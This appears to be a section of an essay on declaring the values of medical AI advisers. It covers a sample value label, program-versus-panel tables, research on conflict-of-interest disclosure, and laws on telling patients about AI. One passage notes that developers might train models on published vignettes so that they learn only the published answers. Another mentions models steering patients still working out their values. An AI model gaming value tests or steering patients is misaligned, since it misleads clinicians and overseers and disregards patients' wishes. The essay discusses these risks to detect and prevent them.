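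| Purpose | Suggests to GPs whether to wait, test, treat or refer an adult. Not for emergencies, and not for patients to use alone. |
| Payer | Westmoor pays Fernhill a fixed yearly fee for each clinic. Fernhill receives no share of any savings. |
| Added instructions | Westmoor has told the program to suggest physiotherapy before a scan for back pain, unless the patient has warning signs. |
| Raters | 62 clinicians rated Fernhill's answers, of whom 51 practise in the United States. No patients took part. The maker of the underlying model doesn't disclose who rated that model. |
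| Languages | English and Spanish. Nobody has tested its leanings in other languages. |
| Default leanings | Towards waiting for back pain, towards testing for chest pain, and towards longer survival over comfort in advanced cancer. |
| Response to patients' wishes | In 60 further vignettes, the patient stated a preference that most of the patient panel thought should change the advice. The advice changed in 41. |
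| Tester | A university group that Westmoor paid, using unpublished vignettes. |

The full version would also give the results on which the leanings are based. The next table shows how often the program and two panels chose the more intensive of two medically reasonable options in 100 vignettes per field. The panels' figures are averages across their members.

| Field | Program | Panel of 40 GPs | Panel of 60 patients |
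|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | 28% | 45% | 51% |
| Chest pain | 71% | 58% | 55% |
| Advanced cancer | 66% | 49% | 38% |

The program chose the more intensive option less often than patients did for back pain and considerably more often for advanced cancer. With 100 vignettes, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although a gap of five points could easily be. Averaging over the three fields hides these differences, because the program then chose the more intensive option 55% of the time and patients 48%.

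The entry on raters lists something as unknown. Declarations should allow this, because companies that have to fill every box may write something vague instead. The declaration includes an entry on the tester because Westmoor had an interest in the result.

A patient with back pain needs only a small part of the declaration. Her doctor's screen might show: "Your insurer pays for this program and has set it to suggest physiotherapy before a scan. In tests, it suggested scans less often than patients would have chosen them. You can ask your doctor about a scan." A patient with advanced cancer would need a message about survival and comfort instead. Both messages describe averages, so the doctor still has to ask what each patient wants.

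### Why ask this of machines when doctors don't do it

Doctors' values vary a great deal and strongly affect the care they give, yet no doctor gives patients a profile of those values, so it can seem unfair to demand one from a machine. One reply is that society shapes doctors' values through training, licensing and professional codes. In NEJM AI's *What Values are in AI?* (2025), Kohane points out that no regulatory framework examines how a model's preferences form. This difference is real but perhaps smaller than it seems, since medical boards don't check whether a cardiologist is one of the "cowboys" who favour intensive treatment.

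A more common reply is that a doctor with unusual values affects a few thousand patients, while one AI system may apply the same leaning to millions. Kohane told the Harvard Gazette that an institution typically picks one model instead of averaging several, and that each model leans in a consistent direction.

The feeding-tube case shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 similar women each see a different doctor, and the doctors act on the values they expressed. About 53 women would have a tube placed against their will. If a woman's family asked for a second opinion, the second doctor would disagree with the first about half the time. If every doctor instead followed the same AI system, either all 100 women would have a tube or none would, depending on which system the hospital had bought, and a second opinion would never differ.

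Doctors won't always follow the system, so the real effect would be smaller. If they followed it half the time and otherwise decided for themselves, about three-quarters of the women would have a tube under a system that recommended it, and about a quarter under one that recommended against it. Two doctors would still disagree more than a third of the time. The choice of model would therefore change the treatment of about half the women, even though doctors remained in charge.

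This argument doesn't show that variation among doctors is good for patients. A woman whose treatment depends on who is on duty hasn't had her values respected either. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* describes good practice as working through such conflicts in light of each patient's values. Neither a random doctor nor a uniform system does this by itself. If a system reliably asked the woman what mattered to her and adapted its advice, its reach would be an advantage.

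Doctors are also less independent of one another than the example assumes, because they share textbooks, guidelines and local habits. A patient in a small town with one clinic may have no more access to a different view than a patient whose hospitals all use the same model. A hospital's unwritten customs can also affect thousands of patients. Scale is therefore a reason to ask more of widely used systems, but it doesn't distinguish all machines from all doctors.

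Because one model can serve many patients, declaring its values also takes much less work for each patient helped. Testers can put 300 vignettes to a model in an afternoon, repeat them after every update and give the results to everyone who uses it. Profiling a country's doctors one by one would take years, and many would reasonably refuse. This seems a better reason for treating models and doctors differently than any claim that models have worse values.

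It also suggests that the duty should grow with a system's reach. A clinic that writes a few instructions for its own use might only need to list them, while a developer whose model advises patients across a country should pay for independent testing in every field and language it serves. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes AI as an opportunity to make explicit the values that medical professionals have often left unspoken. Testing would give participating hospitals that opportunity, because their own doctors would have to answer the vignettes for comparison. The hospitals could publish the range of the doctors' answers, without names, next to the system's results.

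## Whether declaring values protects patients

A declaration of values helps a patient only if she, or somebody acting for her, reads it and responds sensibly. When regulators require doctors and financial advisers to disclose payments, they assume that people will do this, and researchers have often tested that assumption. The VIM label was proposed only in 2026, and the experiments described here tested other declarations, mostly of payments and professional bias, so they apply to the label only by analogy.

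### What advisers and listeners do after a disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was too high, and some of their guessers saw a note about this in large type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives these results in his dissertation:

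| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Guessers moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue jars of coins. Individual guesses were often far too high or too low, so the average error grew by about 30%. The fall in guessers' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

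Cain and his co-authors suggest that disclosure made the advice worse because advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or may feel that warned listeners can look after themselves. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up studies that support the second explanation more clearly. People judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Among advisers who changed their advice after disclosing, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less.

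Publishing a label about a language model's values might make the people who configure it feel freer to mislead, though it presumably won't have that effect on the model itself. An insurer that has declared its preference for physiotherapy could feel entitled to push it harder, and a doctor who has shown a patient the declaration could feel less need to correct for that preference.

The listener's difficulty applies more directly to AI. People can't discount advice properly unless they know which way it leans and by how much. A label based on tests could tell them both, which a financial disclosure does not. But knowing the direction may not help much. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from somebody trying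 to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and his co-authors report an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, where one roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would gain only if the person chose the worse roll. When they recommended it, 52% of people complied without a disclosure and 81% complied after one. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable refusing. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports a similar strain on the relationship in three experiments with medical scenarios, because a patient who refuses after a disclosure may seem to be calling her doctor corrupt.

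A patient using a chatbot alone has nobody to offend, so she should feel less of this pressure. She could still feel it when her doctor recommends what the program suggested. In the die experiments, people resisted bad advice better when the disclosure came from an outside source without the adviser's knowledge, when they chose in private, or when they had time to think. A hospital could therefore send patients the declaration before an appointment instead of having the doctor read it out.

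### Disclosure in real medicine

The closest medical parallel to a value label is a surgeon's admission that surgeons tend to favour surgery. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied recorded consultations at American veterans' hospitals and ran a randomised experiment. They found that the admission increased patients' trust and made them more likely to choose surgery. Surgeons in the recordings also recommended surgery more strongly when they made the admission.

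Patients may have taken the admission as a sign of honesty, or as a reminder that the surgeon was an expert. A notice reading "this program tends to favour testing" could similarly persuade more patients to have tests. It would probably be safer to tell the patient how she can respond to this tendency, for example by asking what would happen if she waited.

Disclosure by letter seems to do less harm, but may not do much good either. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Patients whose appointment reminder letters disclosed these payments knew more about them afterwards, but the letters had no detectable effect on trust or attendance. The study didn't test whether disclosure changed which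 treatments patients chose.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from doctors' behaviour. In 2009 Massachusetts introduced a law requiring public disclosure of drug companies' payments to physicians. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* compared prescriptions by 5,730 physicians in five states and found that those in Massachusetts prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after the law than the others did. The change began before the state released any data, so patients reading about the payments can't have caused it. Some doctors may have changed what they prescribed to avoid looking biased.

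In *Let the Sunshine In*, Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda compared doctors on either side of the state border and also found that prescriptions fell. But the University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* reports that doctors prescribed fewer generic drugs too, which suggests that some patients may have gone without medicines they needed.

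Food labels have had a similar effect on the companies that must print them. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by about 7%, while manufacturers cut the trans fat in their products by about 64%. A value label might likewise protect patients who never read it. A developer that expects to publish how often its program disagrees with patients about advanced cancer has a reason to fix the program first. But the developer could overcorrect, as the Massachusetts doctors may have done, and make the program too reluctant to recommend treatment.

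In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of laboratory studies in which disclosure worked well. In one study, feedback often made an adviser's lie obvious, and in another, listeners could impose a penalty that was certain to take effect. Bias in medicine, however, is usually unintentional and hard to prove. Bias in value judgements is even harder to prove, because when a program chooses between two medically reasonable options, nobody can show that it chose wrongly. A published test partly solves this problem, because a program's choices across 100 cases can reveal a leaning that no single recommendation would.

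### Whether clinicians use model documentation

American regulators withdrew the requirement for 31 source attributes partly because developers reported that most clinicians didn't use them. The American Hospital Association had asked the regulators to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The association represents organisations that buy the software, so its request suggests that some buyers valued the information, but it isn't evidence that the information helped patients.

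The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Unlike a shopper choosing food, a clinician on a ward usually has to use whatever program the hospital has bought, so a label is most useful before the purchase, if someone at the hospital has time to act on it. Many hospitals may not have anyone with the time, and a hospital that doesn't test a model's accuracy is unlikely to study a table of value conflicts. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that, among those using predictive models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias.

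Clinicians who see this information won't necessarily use it well. In the randomised study of deliberately biased models, clinicians who saw explanations beside the predictions recovered little, if any, of the lost accuracy. MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not, and that each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The explanations were images that clinicians had to interpret. A sentence stating that the program recommends scans half as often as patients would choose them is easier to understand, but researchers would still need to test whether it changes decisions.

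### How a declaration can mislead

A declaration that is accurate when a hospital receives it can be wrong a month later if the model has been updated. Chandak and colleagues advise treating a model's value profile as an observation of one version. A declaration can be written to lapse with each update, as the sample one for Fernhill is, but this solves the problem only if the hospital knows about the update. It may not find out if another company supplies the underlying model.

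*A Global Log for Medical AI* (Noori et al., 2025) proposes MEDLOG, a record of what AI systems do in actual care. Each time someone uses a model, the software would record the model's version, the user, the patient, the input, the output and, where known, the outcome. Hospitals could use the log to detect changes that nobody announced. Suppose a program recommends scans for 28% of 1,000 patients with back pain in the month before an update and 36% of 1,000 in the month after. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the patients might have been sicker in the second month. The hospital should then give both versions the same vignettes to check whether the model caused the change.

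MEDLOG has drawbacks too. It would hold sensitive records, and someone would have to pay to store and analyse them. It would also omit a patient's wishes unless someone had typed them in.

Averaging across fields is another weakness, because it can hide differences such as a program that may favour treatment in cardiology and restraint in orthopaedics. Reporting each field separately solves this but requires many more human answers. The physicians in Chandak's study took about an hour to answer 50 dilemmas. At that rate, having 60 people answer 100 vignettes in each of ten fields would take about 1,200 hours in total. Testing the model is quick, so most of the work is collecting people's answers. A hospital could start with the fields in which patients' preferences matter most, such as cancer and end-of-life care.

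Developers may also train their models on published vignettes, such as Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas. This training could improve a model if it learned to respect patients' wishes in every case, but it might learn only the published answers. Testers can check for this by comparing the model's choices on published and unpublished vignettes of the same kind. Regularly replacing the vignettes also helps, but testers should keep some secret ones from year to year so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

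The hardest problem is that the categories vary between ethical traditions. The four principles come from American bioethics. The Barcelona Declaration of 1998, drawn up by European scholars, instead lists autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability. Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian medicine has a principle of family determination that can't be reduced to the Western principle of self-determination. Suppose a model helps a son keep a diagnosis from his father. That choice could produce two different profiles, because an American reviewer would probably record a violation of autonomy, whereas a reviewer who accepted Fan's principle might record respect for the family's proper role.

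Raanan Gillon, a British defender of the four principles, holds that people in any culture can accept them and disagree only about their scope and weight. He may be right about the principles in their most general form, but reviewers have to apply them to cases to produce a label, and even the American physicians who retagged the dilemmas often disagreed. A label could avoid much of this disagreement by reporting decisions directly, for example "when families asked to withhold a diagnosis, the program agreed in 30 cases out of 100". Somebody still has to choose the cases, so people from the communities that will use the program should help write them.

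### Adapting advice, consulting several models and listing options

A program might help a patient more by asking what she wants and adapting its advice than by telling her its default leaning. Good evidence supports helping people clarify their preferences. A 2024 Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials of decision aids, which explain the options and often help patients consider what matters to them. The aids improved patients' knowledge and made their choices more likely to match their values.

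It is less certain that language models adapt well enough. Basu found that they acknowledged patients' wishes but changed their advice only modestly. Chandak and colleagues also describe the current evidence as showing limited steerability, and they cite work in which training a model on a narrow task led to bad behaviour elsewhere. Developers who train a model to follow patients' values should therefore check that it hasn't become worse at something else. Basu also raises a concern from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that a model may steer patients who are still working out what they value.

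A program that adapts to each patient's preferences would still need to declare its values, because it has to choose which questions to ask, what to recommend to someone with no clear preference, and how much a patient's stated wishes should change its advice. It could also still be following an insurer's instruction to save money, however carefully it asked about pain.

Showing answers from several models would reveal disagreements that a single answer would not. Chandak and colleagues found that the value profiles of 12 models differed from one another about as much as those of 25 physicians. But a hospital that picked GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 would have three models that all gave autonomy far less weight than the physicians did. If the screen showed only a majority vote, the patient might not see any disagreement. Running several models also costs more and takes longer.

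The coin and house-price researchers found that a second opinion made disclosure more useful, but only under demanding conditions. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, listeners had to receive both opinions at once and know which adviser had a conflict of interest, and that adviser's advice had to be clearly biased. Every model has values, so none can serve as the unconflicted adviser. The hospital would have to explain how the models differ, and should also declare who chose them, what leanings they share and whether they all received the same instructions.

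The simplest alternative is to present the options without a recommendation, which would remove a strong influence on patients. Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues (2002) found that people given hypothetical medical choices often followed a physician's recommendation even when they would otherwise have preferred a different option. Starke and colleagues similarly suggest that systems could sometimes ask doctors pointed questions instead of giving clear-cut answers.

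But many patients want advice. In a national US survey published by Wendy Levinson and colleagues in 2005, 96% of people wanted their doctor to offer choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Withholding a recommendation can mislead patients when one option is plainly better, as with antibiotics for bacterial meningitis. Starke and colleagues warn that excessive caution in such cases is as misleading as false confidence.

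A list of options also reflects values. If a program omits waiting as an option for the short boy, or describes chemotherapy's effect on survival before its effect on daily life, it influences the decision without recommending anything. The declaration would need to state how the developer chose the options, their order and the outcomes described for each.

### Telling patients that AI was used

All these declarations assume that the patient knows a program was involved. Telling her may reduce her trust in good advice. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its stated source. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they believed AI had produced it. Saying that a doctor had worked with the AI didn't remove these effects.

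The effect may be smaller in routine messages. In a survey experiment by Joanna Cavalier and colleagues (2025), patients slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to those written by clinicians, and were only a little less satisfied when told that AI had drafted a reply. In 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), mostly about other kinds of work, people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI, but less still if somebody else revealed it.

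Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether clinicians have a duty to tell patients that AI is involved in their care. One argument for the duty is that patients care whether it is. When Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to choose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, 53% chose the doctor and 47% the AI. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, and patients can't exercise that right without knowing that AI is involved.

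Joshua Hatherley rejects a duty to disclose in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. He is unconvinced by the arguments from risk, patients' rights, relevance to patients' decisions, and autonomy, and warns that compulsory disclosure could help hospitals and companies avoid blame when they use a system badly. This is a serious danger if signing a consent form comes to count as accepting the system's errors. But a legislature could require disclosure and state that it doesn't reduce anyone's liability.

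Doctors don't list every instrument or textbook they use, and I. Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that American law on informed consent would generally not require them to mention AI. Some states have since passed laws that require disclosure in certain cases. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, even though they must also review the results themselves.

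The Californian exemption makes sense if the notice is meant to warn patients about unchecked errors. It makes less sense for values, because a doctor can confirm every fact in a recommendation without noticing that it favours a longer life over a more comfortable one. Michelle Mello and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* in 2025 that the duty to notify patients should depend on the risk of harm and on whether patients could act on the information. By that test, doctors need not tell a patient about software that sharpens a scan, but they should tell her about a program that ranks her cancer treatments by survival, because she can ask them to rank the treatments again by how each would make her feel.
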